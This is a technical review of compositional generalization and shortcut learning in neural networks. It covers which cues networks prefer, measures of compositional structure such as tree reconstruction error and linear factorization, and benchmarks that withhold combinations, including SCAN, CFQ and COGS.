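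The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, so the networks weren't kernel models. Their agreement with the theory is only qualitative, and the size of the error didn't follow the formula exactly. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to produce disentangled representations of simple shapes. These representations were only partly compositional by the theory's definition, and a higher $S$ was not associated with smaller errors on the addition task. The formula for $m$ is therefore unreliable for representations learned from pictures, although most of these models showed the shortcut pattern on the context task.

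Networks that change their representation can also do more than the theory allows. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small ReLU networks from very small initial weights, the networks solved transitive equivalence. Each hidden unit came to respond the same way to equivalent items, so a unit that had learned (A, B) and (B, C) also responded correctly to (A, C). A convolutional network also partly solved the task if the digits were far enough apart. But the small networks still failed the hardest context task, for the same reason as the kernel models.

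### Which cue wins when all fit equally well

In the context task, the missing combinations favour a shortcut. In a strictly diagonal dataset, by contrast, all the cues predict the label equally well, so any preference must come from the network and the nature of the cues. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this preference. The researchers trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation had three values each and were perfectly correlated. They then tested the networks on all combinations and scored the answers against each cue in turn.

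A fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer all relied on colour, with close to 100% accuracy on the colour labels. The residual network relied on it slightly less and also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on scale. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age. The order was stable over ten runs with different starting weights.

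Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. For each cue, they looked for the smallest residual network that could memorize its labels. The network needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theory suggests that randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. If so, solutions that use colour fill much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. To check this, they took networks that used shape, scale or orientation, shifted their weights by random amounts and retrained them on the diagonal data. The larger the shift, the more often these networks switched to colour. Networks that already used colour kept using it even after large shifts.

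The explanation is less well supported than the preference itself. The number of parameters is a rough measure of complexity, and with four cues a random order would match the predicted one one time in 24. Later work also suggests that the preference is less fixed than Scimeca and colleagues imply by calling it "inborn". *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on pairs of image tiles that predicted the label equally well. Standard ReLU networks were prone to the shortcut, but other activation functions could steer the network towards either tile.

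The amount of data matters as well, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and the second cost grows with the number of training examples. A network should therefore switch from a simple bias cue to a more complex but more accurate task cue at

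$$N = \frac{L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{bias}}}{d_{\text{bias}} - d_{\text{task}}},$$

where $L$ is the length of a rule's description and $d$ its cost per example. If the task rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per picture, the switch comes at 50,000 pictures. On strictly diagonal data the rules are equally accurate, so the denominator is zero and the switch never comes.

In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data could also do harm when the pictures contained small watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive in training. The networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks at larger amounts.

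Later training can also undo a network's reliance on a good cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied how well texture predicted the label early in training. Networks relied less on texture when it conflicted with the object if texture had been a weak predictor at first. But fine-tuning on data rich in the shortcut could quickly erase this benefit, so starting with balanced data does not give lasting protection.

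### Separate inputs that later layers mix again

In the experiments on cue preference, the networks had to extract the cues from pixels. Liang et al. removed this difficulty by giving their network a horizontal position $x$ and a vertical position $y$ through separate input units. The network had to draw a picture with one blurred spot at that position. Training covered every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ but left out the spots in a square region. Given a position in that region, the network drew several spots where spots had appeared in training. It had memorized the training pictures, and it responded to a new pair of $x$ and $y$ by overlaying pictures with the same $x$ on pictures with the same $y$.

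This is roughly what an additive model would do. In the correct picture, a pixel's brightness is the product of a horizontal term and a vertical term, so it is high only if the pixel is close to the spot in both directions. A sum of one picture for $x$ and one for $y$ can't reproduce this product.

To find where the separation broke down, Liang et al. measured each layer's response to small changes in position. Let $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ be the squared lengths of the changes in the layer's activity when $x$ or $y$ moves slightly, and $g_{xy}$ the inner product of the two changes. The measure is

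$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}.$$

The measure equals 1 if the two changes are orthogonal, as the previous section's theorem requires, and 0.5 if they are identical. It declined gradually from layer to layer. Liang et al. attribute the decline to the hole in the training data. They argue that the layers have to stretch and bend the representation to turn a complete square of inputs into a set of pictures with a hole in it, and that this mixes the coordinates.

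Their remedy, which they call forced rendering, is to make the network draw the coordinates separately before combining them. In one version, every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ has its own picture-sized grid of weights. Penalties during training push each grid towards a simple pattern, and stripes emerge, vertical for $x$ and horizontal for $y$. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. With them, it could draw spots even in a missing corner, where it had to extrapolate.

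The other version changes only the data, adding pictures of single stripes, each of which shows one coordinate without the other. Trained on stripes alone, the network responded to a new pair of coordinates with a cross, the sum of two stripes. Training on a modest number of ordinary spots then led it to keep only the intersection. For pictures $N$ pixels wide, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to $N$, compared with about $N^3$ for training on spots alone.

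The stripes work because the researchers already know the parts and can show each one alone. That is easy for coordinates but hard for shape and colour, since a picture can't show a colour without some shape. Liang et al. call their task a toy and don't claim that the approach works everywhere. A network that draws pictures has to expand two numbers into many pixels, while a classifier reduces many pixels to a label, so a classifier's layers may not mix the parts in the same way.

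### Why a rule appears gradually, suddenly or never

A network may perform poorly on new combinations because it needs more training, or because its training data don't determine the answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) shows how to tell these cases apart in a simple model. The model gives each entity a position in space and each relation a displacement. To learn that relation $r$ leads from $a$ to $b$, it adjusts these positions and displacements until $a + r = b$. On a map, for example, the relations might be steps east, north and north-east, and the compositional rule is that a north-east step equals an east step plus a north step. Nothing in the model enforces this rule, so it has to follow from the training facts.

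Each fact is a linear equation, and together the facts constrain some directions in the space of positions and displacements more strongly than others. In the single-layer model, the error in a rule after training time $t$ is

$$\sum_k c_k\, e^{-\lambda_k t / \tau},$$

where $c_k$ is the initial error along direction $k$, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the facts constrain this direction, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Strongly constrained directions settle quickly and weakly constrained ones slowly. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, that part of the error never shrinks. A rule is determined by the data only if it doesn't depend on any such direction.

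Rydel tested this on 200 artificial worlds with networks of one, two and three layers. When the facts determined all 16 rules but supported them unequally, the rules emerged at different times. The median time ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data in single-layer networks, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 in three-layer networks.

In another experiment, the north-east facts involved different places from the east and north facts, so no fact connected the relations and the networks could fit every fact without learning the rule. Rydel then added one fact that joined the two ends of an east-then-north path. After 2,000 more passes, single-layer networks answered 77.4% of the withheld questions correctly, and deeper ones answered all of them. Without the extra fact, accuracy stayed between 2.6% and 10.9%.

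One fact can also settle many questions at once. When networks learned two maps with no connection between them, they could answer almost none of 80 questions about routes from one map to the other. The unconnected maps have the same ambiguity as the grid with two separate blocks. Adding a single linking fact eventually allowed the networks to answer between 77.8 and 80 of the questions on average. Three-layer networks still typically took 2,250 passes to reach 72 correct answers, and single-layer ones took about 24,000. In most worlds, the networks also temporarily got some of their original facts wrong while the maps moved into place.

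The theory predicted these times closely, but it covers only linear networks and additive rules. Rydel's model also stores facts only by adjusting the entities and relations they share, with no separate units for exact combinations, so it can't develop a memorization leak. A nonlinear network could still fail on a rule that its training data fully determine.

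## Measuring compositional structure inside a network

If a representation is a sum of one vector for each concept value, we can estimate those vectors and measure how much of the representation they leave unexplained. Most measures of compositional structure are versions of this idea. They require us to name the concepts in advance and to have labelled pictures from well beyond the diagonal of the grid of colours and shapes. With only red circles, green triangles and blue squares, the sums could always match the three representations exactly, so every network would look perfectly compositional.

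### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas proposed a general version, tree reconstruction error (TRE). The evaluator first chooses a distance between representations and a rule for composing two representations into one. An optimizer then looks for one vector per primitive (circle, square, red, blue) so that the composed vectors come as close as possible to the real ones. If $f(x_i)$ is the real representation of input $x_i$ and $\hat f(x_i)$ the composed one, the score is the average distance $\delta$ between them:

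$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f(x_i)\big).$$

A score of zero means that the rule reproduces every representation exactly.

For example, we can take the parallelogram from the section on geometry and move the red square from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 5)$. If the composition rule is addition and the distance is Euclidean, one best fit is circle $(0, 0)$, square $(1, 3)$, blue $(0, -1)$ and red $(2, 1)$.

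| | Real representation | Fitted sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| red circle | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| blue square | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| red square | (3, 5) | (3, 4) | 1 |

The tree reconstruction error is 1. Predicting the red square from the other three points puts it at $(3, 1)$, 4 away from its real position. The fit spreads this gap evenly over the four cells.

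An error of 1 means little by itself, because doubling every vector would double the error. A network that maps every picture to zero would also have zero error. Andreas saw a mild form of this second problem while training a network to recognize visual concepts from two examples. The error was low at first, when the representations hardly distinguished the inputs, then rose and later fell again. A low error is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the representations carry information about the inputs.

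To check the measure against human judgement, Andreas applied it to vectors for two-word phrases. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. As expected, errors tended to be lower for phrases that people rated as more compositional, though the correlation was modest (−0.34).

The score was only loosely related to generalization in his 100 pairs of communicating networks, described in the first section. Each pair communicated about two objects with two attributes each, and a third of the possible object pairs never occurred in training. The error had a correlation of 0.50 with the gap between training and test reward and 0.57 with the reward itself, so more compositional codes tended to have smaller gaps but also to earn less. Trivial codes can't fully explain the lower reward, because both correlations remained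 (0.60 and 0.38) among pairs that earned more than half the possible reward on new objects. Two codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 but earned almost the same test reward, 0.61 and 0.59.

### How much freedom to give the composition rule

Addition can't record which colour belongs to which object. For the two-object messages, Andreas therefore combined the vectors for the two parts, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, as $A\theta + B\theta'$, and fitted the matrices $A$ and $B$ along with the vectors.

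Giving the rule too much freedom makes the score meaningless. Andreas points out that if every input has its own description, some rule always achieves zero error, because it can list the answer for each combination. In the example above, the rule would map "square" and "red" to $(3, 5)$.

Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) found in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* that even a small neural network is flexible enough to cause this problem. They wrote codes by hand for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. Two of the codes assigned letters to objects at random, so their messages had no parts with a stable meaning. These codes should have high errors, and they did with a linear composition rule, but their errors were low when the rule was a two-layer network.

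A rule can also be too strict. Some of Korbak and colleagues' codes were systematic but did not have one letter per concept. One expressed "circle" as "not a box". Of the seven measures they compared, only tree reconstruction error with a linear rule gave all these codes high scores. A reported error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule, and the evaluator should preferably choose the rule before seeing the results.

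### The linear-factorization score

Uselis and colleagues, whose necessity theorem motivates the score, fix the rule as addition and replace the optimizer with averages. They subtract the overall mean from all representations, and then the vector for "red" is the average over all red pictures. If the pictures fill the grid evenly, red occurs equally often with every shape, so the shapes cancel out. The score compares the squared errors of the sums with the total variation:

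$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \big\| z(c) - \sum_i u_{i,c_i} \big\|^2}{\sum_c \| z(c) \|^2},$$

where $z(c)$ is the centred representation of combination $c$ and $u_{i,c_i}$ the vector for its value of concept $i$. In the example, the squared errors add up to 4 and the total variation is 22, so $R^2$ is 0.82. Doubling every vector no longer changes the score.

The averages are misleading when the grid is uneven. If most red objects were circles, the vector for red would contain some of the vector for circle. ImageNet-AO, one of the datasets in the study, consists of images described by an adjective and a noun. Many combinations are missing, so the researchers solved a system of linear equations for the vectors instead of averaging.

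A trained network's representation also contains information about unlisted concepts, such as lighting, and this information would count as error. Uselis and colleagues therefore train a linear readout, called a probe, for each listed concept on the frozen representation. They then project the representations onto the space spanned by the probes' weight vectors and discard the rest.

They also whiten the result, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. To see why, let $s = \pm 1$ be the shape and $b = \pm 1$ the colour, and let $z = (10b,\; sb)$. The first coordinate encodes colour strongly. The second depends only on the combination, and no sum of a shape part and a colour part can reproduce it. Yet $R^2$ is 0.99, because colour accounts for 100/101 of the variance. After whitening, both coordinates count equally and the score is 0.5. In a similar illustration by Uselis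 and colleagues, whitening lowered the score from 0.991 to 0.564 for a representation with no information about one of its two concepts. A representation can therefore fail completely on one concept and still score about a half after whitening.

Projection can also give a perfect score to a network that has only memorized the combinations. Suppose a network works like a lookup table and gives each cell of a 2 by 2 grid its own coordinate, so that the red circle is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the blue circle $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and so on. Without projection, $R^2$ is 2/3. Probes trained on all four cells identify every shape and colour correctly, but projecting onto their weights removes exactly the direction in which the sums fail, so the score rises to 1. Training the probes on only part of the grid reduces this effect. Uselis and colleagues found that the score levelled off as they trained the probes on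 more combinations, then jumped when the training set approached the full grid, which fits this explanation.

### The orthogonality score

The same fitted vectors show whether different concepts occupy different directions. For each concept, Uselis and colleagues subtract the mean of its vectors and scale the results to length 1. They then take one value from each of two concepts, compute the absolute cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and average over all such pairs. The result is 0 if the concepts are orthogonal and 1 if they are parallel. In the worked example, changing blue to red moves the fitted sum by $(2, 2)$ and changing a circle to a square moves it by $(1, 3)$. The cosine is

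$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.89,$$

so a readout for colour would find it hard to ignore shape, even though $R^2$ was 0.82.

This score uses the original representations, without projection or whitening. Whitening would defeat its purpose by turning any tilted parallelogram into a square. Averaging over many pairs of concepts can also hide a single bad pair, which is enough for a shortcut.

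### What a network gets without learning anything

On a small grid, sums fit well by chance. When the four points on a 2 by 2 grid are random, the fit has an average $R^2$ of 2/3, the same as for the lookup table. With $n$ values for each of the two concepts, the average is $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.18 on a 10 by 10 grid. It is close to zero on the large grids that Uselis and colleagues used.

But an untrained network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42 on the three main datasets. This is probably because pictures that share a part also share pixels, and random layers preserve some of this similarity. Only the amount by which a trained network's score exceeds such a baseline is evidence that training produced compositional structure.

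The orthogonality score needs the baseline for a different reason, which is that a random network can score much higher than random directions would. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, but the random network averaged 0.32 across concepts, probably because its representations vary in only a few directions. The trained models averaged around 0.1, clearly closer to orthogonal than the random network.

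Raw pixels can pass for compositional structure too, as Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, showed with scenes of several objects. Each of their tests uses four scenes. Scene B is scene A with, say, two blue cubes added, and scene D is scene C with the same cubes added in the same places. If the representation handles objects separately, $z_B - z_A + z_C$ should equal $z_D$. The score is

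$$1 - \frac{\| z_B - z_A + z_C - z_D \|}{\text{average of the same distance with a random scene in place of } D}.$$

When the objects hardly overlap, the test is trivial. Raw pixels score 97.18% because an added cube changes only the pixels it covers. With strong occlusion, the cube may hide part of another object in scene D but not in scene B, so the same addition changes the pixels differently in the two scenes, and the raw-pixel score drops to 75.47%. Xie and colleagues therefore chose 1,600 test cases with strong occlusion and compared every network with the raw pixels.

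The test also checks for representations that discard information, by comparing the real D with false versions in which one object is missing or different, one attribute has changed, or the image is B − A + C computed on the pixels. A network gets a score only if the real D fits better than each kind of false version significantly more than half the time. A network that maps every input to zero fails this test, whereas tree reconstruction error would reward it.

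Slot Attention is a model designed to store each object in its own block of numbers, called a slot. It separated the objects' outlines almost perfectly, with 95.5% on a standard segmentation score, but reached only 48.55% on the four-scene test, well below the score for raw pixels. One cause was that it often stored the same object in two slots, which the segmentation score doesn't penalize.

### A successful probe is weak evidence

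Many studies test only decodability, which is whether a probe can predict a concept from the representation. In their earlier study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues measured it by training probes on balanced data that included the combinations withheld from the network. High accuracy shows that a linear readout can extract the concept, but not that a readout trained on some combinations will work on others.

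With the lookup table, probes trained on all four cells are perfectly accurate. But if training omits the red square, the probes learn nothing about its coordinate, so they give it a default answer unrelated to its shape or colour. In a less extreme case, Uselis and colleagues constructed representations in which linear readouts were right about every combination, although $R^2$ was as low as 0.32. The study of data scaling also reports a middle phase in networks trained from scratch. With a moderate variety of combinations, the networks learned features that distinguished the concepts but were not additive, and linear factorization appeared only with high variety.

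Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that probes can succeed even when a network has learned nothing. They passed points from a square through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. When the network had random weights and about 100 hidden units, a probe could recover both coordinates of a point almost perfectly. This is possible because some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features will approximate almost any smooth function.

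One proposal is to also run the regression in the other direction, using a linear function of the known properties to predict the representation. Reverse predictivity is the share of the representation's variance that this function explains. In the simulation with 1,024 hidden units, probes recovered the coordinates perfectly from networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 with the penalty, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for random weights.

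Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels, on drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the representation (2% in an untrained copy). The twelve position coordinates can explain at most the variance along the twelve directions in which the representation varies most, which was 61% of the total in one of the two drawing styles. The positions explained about a third of this maximum.

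The low figure does not by itself count against compositional structure, because a network could keep position in its own directions and use the others for clothing, colour and drawing style. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that properties encoded along a curve or in directions with little variance also score low. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the representation concerns the listed properties, while the projected $R^2$ measures whether those properties add up in the directions the probes use. The rest of the representation still matters for spurious correlations, because a readout trained on diagonal data can use it.

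Their third test is closer to the problem of recombining parts. They trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, with the figures' positions encoded in the same way. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. DINOv3's directions for position therefore partly carried over to the other style, and its lead over the untrained copy did not shrink.

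### Behaviour and representation

None of these measures shows whether a network uses the structure they detect. Vegner and colleagues stress that researchers can decode a property from a network that doesn't rely on it, even when the property is irrelevant to the task or varies at random. Intervening on the network gives stronger evidence. Vegner and colleagues cite studies in which researchers extracted components from a trained language model, inserted them in other contexts and obtained predictable outputs.

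Correct behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of compositional structure. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns a system's answers, from representational systematicity, which concerns the structure that produces them. Psychologists have had the same difficulty when studying animals. Some animals could match a pair of identical shapes to another identical pair, apparently because they understood "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that certain animals were responding to how varied the items were. Likewise, a network may name a green circle correctly by using a shortcut that happens to work in that case. Correct answers are therefore evidence of compositional structure only to the extent that simpler strategies can be ruled out.

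A network's failure on new combinations is also ambiguous evidence about its representations, because a later layer can spoil what an earlier one represents well. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer on a task that required it to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the network's activations, but the network still failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

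## Measuring performance on unseen combinations

The most direct test of whether a network can recombine concepts uses only its answers. Researchers choose the concepts, withhold some combinations of them, train the network on the rest and score it on pictures of the withheld combinations. They also need to score it on new pictures of the combinations it trained on. If a network can't recognize a red circle after training on red circles, its failure on a green one isn't evidence that it can't recombine concepts.

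### Choosing the cells to withhold

Measured performance depends heavily on which combinations are withheld from training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice with a number $c$, the compositional similarity index. Every withheld combination shares at least $c$ concept values with the closest training combination, and the hardest ones share exactly $c$.

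To build such a split, they mark some values of each concept as restricted and withhold from training every combination with more than $c$ restricted values. Suppose the concepts are shape, colour and size, and the restricted values are square, blue and large. With $c = 2$, only large blue squares are missing. With $c = 1$, large red squares, small blue squares and large blue circles are missing too, so the closest training picture to a large blue square shares only one value with it. With $c = 0$, squares never occur in training, which makes the task extrapolation.

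A network that has merged shape and size into a single feature can pass the test at $c = 2$, because the training data contain large squares in other colours. At $c = 1$ the training data contain no large squares, so the merged feature has no training examples of that combination.

As in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, the missing cells also create a shortcut. At $c = 1$, no large object in the training set is a square, so a network that uses size to predict shape will misclassify large squares.

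Earlier studies often withheld combinations of two concepts at a time and trained a new network for each pair, which takes 15 networks for six concepts. Camposampiero and colleagues' method covers all the concepts in one training run.

### Five thousand image networks

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six image collections. They scored them by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if the network names every concept correctly. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small residual network, on Shapes3D, dSprites (drawings of simple shapes) and MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm holding objects). The figures in brackets are the share of all combinations used for training, calculated here from the restricted values that the paper lists.

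| $c$ | Shapes3D (5 concepts) | dSprites (4 concepts) | MPI3D (6 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% (57%) | 21% (32%) | 42% (54%) |
| 2 | 100% (62%) | 87% (63%) | 56% (63%) |
| 3 | 100% (60%) | 98% (57%) | 95% (74%) |
| 4 | 100% (62%) | – | 66% (59%) |
| 5 | – | – | 96% (71%) |

On fresh pictures of familiar combinations, the same networks scored above 99% throughout. At $c = 0$, practically every model scored zero.

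Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the differences entirely to $c$, since they meant to train on about 60% of the combinations each time. The Shapes3D results support this, because accuracy rises from 85% to 100% between $c = 1$ and $c = 2$ even though the training shares are nearly equal. The other two collections are less clear. On dSprites, the training share roughly doubles between the first two rows. On MPI3D, accuracy falls from 95% to 66% when $c$ rises from 3 to 4, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the training share also falls at that point. Similarity and the number of training combinations evidently both matter, but these two columns can't separate their effects.

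Withholding very few combinations can make a model seem to generalize better than it does. The dSprites experiment at $c = 1$ also held out one extra combination for validation. ResNet-18 scored 100% on that combination but 21% on the main test set.

At $c = 1$, average accuracy across the six collections was about 14% for a simple fully connected network, 36% for ResNet-18 and 43% for ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network. A system with a separate ResNet-18 for each concept reached 67%. Giving each concept only its own first layer and sharing the rest raised ResNet-18's average by 23 points and increased the number of weights by 6% to 16%, compared with 300% to 600% for fully separate networks. Even fully separate networks can make errors on unseen combinations, because a network trained only to name shapes can still use size as evidence.

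The arrangement of the cells matters as well as their overlap. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses about 152,000 realistic generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one design, each breed appears mostly on its own background (97% or 87% of the time) and otherwise on a background that all four breeds share, which connects the grid. In the other, two breeds appear on two backgrounds and the other two breeds on two different ones, forming the two separate blocks described in the section on geometry. Its test swaps the backgrounds.

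An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 averaged 69% accuracy on the connected design and 57% on the block design, compared with 25% for guessing. This order fits the theory, but the designs also use different backgrounds, so it is weak evidence. Three versions of the block design that differed only in which breeds went with which backgrounds gave accuracies of 73%, 51% and 47%. Lynch and colleagues picked the versions by how well ordinary training did on them and offer no theoretical reason for the differences.

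### Balanced and worst-cell accuracy

Tests of bias use the same grid but score only the task cue. The training set may also contain a few off-diagonal pictures. Researchers have to report the share of these pictures along with the result, because small increases in that share greatly improved accuracy in the coloured-digit experiments of the first section.

Average accuracy is nearly useless here if the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a network must predict gender from photographs of faces, and hair colour is the bias cue. The group sizes below are theirs, but the accuracies of the three networks are invented for illustration.

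| Group | Share of pictures | Uses only hair colour | Uses mostly hair colour | Uses mostly the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blonde women | 50% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| dark-haired men | 40% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| blonde men | 3% | 0% | 30% | 88% |
| dark-haired women | 7% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| **average over pictures** | | 90% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| **average over groups** | | 50% | 71.3% | 90.5% |
| **worst group** | | 0% | 30% | 88% |

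The second network has the highest average accuracy of the three, although it misclassifies seven in ten blonde men. The third network is well ahead on balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the cells with equal weight. Worst-cell accuracy is stricter still. Like the worst row in the earlier proof, it is a lower bound: overall accuracy cannot fall below it when only the frequencies of the cells change.

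The worst cell is usually rare, so its score is noisy. With 50 test pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Taking the minimum over many cells also biases the score downward. If a network were exactly 80% accurate in each of 100 such cells, the lowest measured score would typically be around 66%. Both measures also require labels for the bias cue, so they can't detect reliance on a cue that nobody labeled.

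### Finding out which cue a network uses

A low score on a balanced test set doesn't say what the network used instead of the task cue. The labelling test from the first section does, provided the cue is on the list. Scimeca and colleagues define it for $K$ cues with $L$ values each. If $X_{i_1, \dots, i_K}$ is a picture whose cues have the values $i_1$ to $i_K$, the network's unbiased accuracy for cue $k$ is

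$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_K} \Pr\big[f(X_{i_1, \dots, i_K}) = i_k\big].$$

The sum includes every cell, even those on the diagonal. If a network scores 100% for one cue, it must score exactly $1/L$ for every other cue. On the 3 by 3 grid, those other scores are 33%, which comes entirely from the diagonal, so they would be 0% on the six off-diagonal cells alone.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The odd rule from the second section, which gives every off-diagonal picture the class that matches neither its shape nor its colour, scores 33% under both labellings. A network that ignores the picture and always answers A gets the same two scores, so one also has to check accuracy on the diagonal, where the odd rule scores 100%.

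In their experiment with faces, Scimeca and colleagues found some networks with perfect accuracy on the diagonal whose behaviour no single one of the three labelled cues could fully explain. They suspect that these networks used a further, unlabelled cue, but a mixture of the labelled cues could also explain the result. For example, a network that took a majority vote of three two-valued cues would be right on the whole diagonal and score 75% for each cue across all combinations.

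The other diagnostic changes one cue in an input and compares the network's answers before and after. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two versions. If one alters the task cue and accuracy hardly drops, the network must be relying on something else, though the test doesn't show what. If one alters a bias cue and accuracy drops, the network relies on that cue. To test for reliance on texture, one can fill the object's outline with another texture or repaint the whole picture with a style-transfer program. In film reviews, human editors can reverse the verdict with a few words, by suggesting sarcasm or by turning a fact into something the reviewer had hoped for. A network that relies only on which words occur will often miss the change.

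Editing one attribute of an image is the closest practical test of counterfactual invariance, but it works only if the edit changes nothing else. Filling an outline with elephant skin also makes the picture unlike anything in training, which alone may lower accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues note that style transfer is less abrupt. Counting changed answers is also better than comparing accuracies. If recolouring turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the network uses colour.

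### SCAN, CFQ and COGS

Language researchers began testing models on withheld combinations early on, and three benchmarks became standard. In SCAN (2018), a model has to translate commands such as "jump twice and walk right" into action sequences. In one version, "jump" appears only on its own in training but within longer commands in the test, and in another, the test requires longer action sequences than any in training. In CFQ (2020), the model has to translate questions, for example about film directors, into database queries. Its splits keep the individual elements about equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. In COGS (2020), the model has to translate English sentences into logical forms. A separate test set contains new combinations, such as a noun used as an object after appearing only as a subject in training.

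Early models did badly on unseen combinations. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that the first networks tested on SCAN learned the training commands but failed "catastrophically" on recombinations. It also reports that transformers scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of COGS sentences but 16% to 35% on new kinds. According to *CompoST* (2025), transformers tested on CFQ did well on similar compositions but much worse on structurally new ones.

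Specialized methods have since reached near-perfect scores on these benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) argues that these methods need either extra generated training data or drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond the benchmarks. General-purpose language models are less consistent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

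| Test | Imitating correct outputs | Adding reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 12% and 18% | up to 23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" in new commands | 69% and 78% | up to 79% |
| COGS | 81% and 82% | up to 84% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 79% and 81% | up to 84% |

When the models trained by imitation got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was common in training, much as an image network defaults to a familiar cell. These models are small by current standards, so their scores give little evidence of what the strongest systems can do. Recent work also relies less on SCAN. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses it to check that the researchers had reproduced an earlier method correctly.

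### Leakage and misleading averages

A combination missing from the training set may still have appeared in the network's earlier training. Developers often start from a network that someone else trained on millions of pictures or a large part of the web, and Mucsányi and colleagues argue that this brings the entire earlier dataset into the experiment. For example, the networks that Lynch and colleagues used with their dog pictures had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many dogs. A good score then shows that the network can handle the withheld combinations, but not that it learned to do so by recombining the parts in the remaining cells.

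It may not matter to a user whether a model can generalize to new combinations or has already seen them all in training. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system trained on everybody in the world would never need to generalize to a new face. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, describes the prevailing strategy as making the training data so large that few inputs are new to the model. But he adds that no dataset can cover every possible case, and a high score that comes from coverage gives no reason to expect success on combinations missing from the training data.

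Pretraining doesn't always raise scores. In the experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues at $c = 1$, a larger residual network, ResNet-101, did worse on all six datasets when it started from ImageNet weights. On I-RAVEN, a set of simple black-and-white figures, it scored 8% instead of 34%. ImageNet contains few pictures like these, so pretraining on it is very unlikely to have revealed the answers.

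Information about the test set can also leak through the choice of model. Mucsányi and colleagues criticize *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* for comparing several versions of its method on the image styles it was supposed to generalize to, and keeping the best. The versions' average scores ranged from 81.05% to 82.91%, against 79.94% for the baseline, so much of the reported improvement depended on that choice.

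Camposampiero and colleagues selected each model by its accuracy on familiar combinations. In their experiments with pairs of concepts, the selected models scored on average 9.26 percentage points below the best test accuracy that the same networks reached during training. Someone who used the test set to decide when to stop training could have reported that difference as progress. Selecting by accuracy on one withheld combination also avoided using the test set, but the gap was no smaller, at 9.97 points. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing all settings without the test set and using it about once per project, though they concede that researchers can't measure progress on a benchmark without gradually fitting their methods to it.

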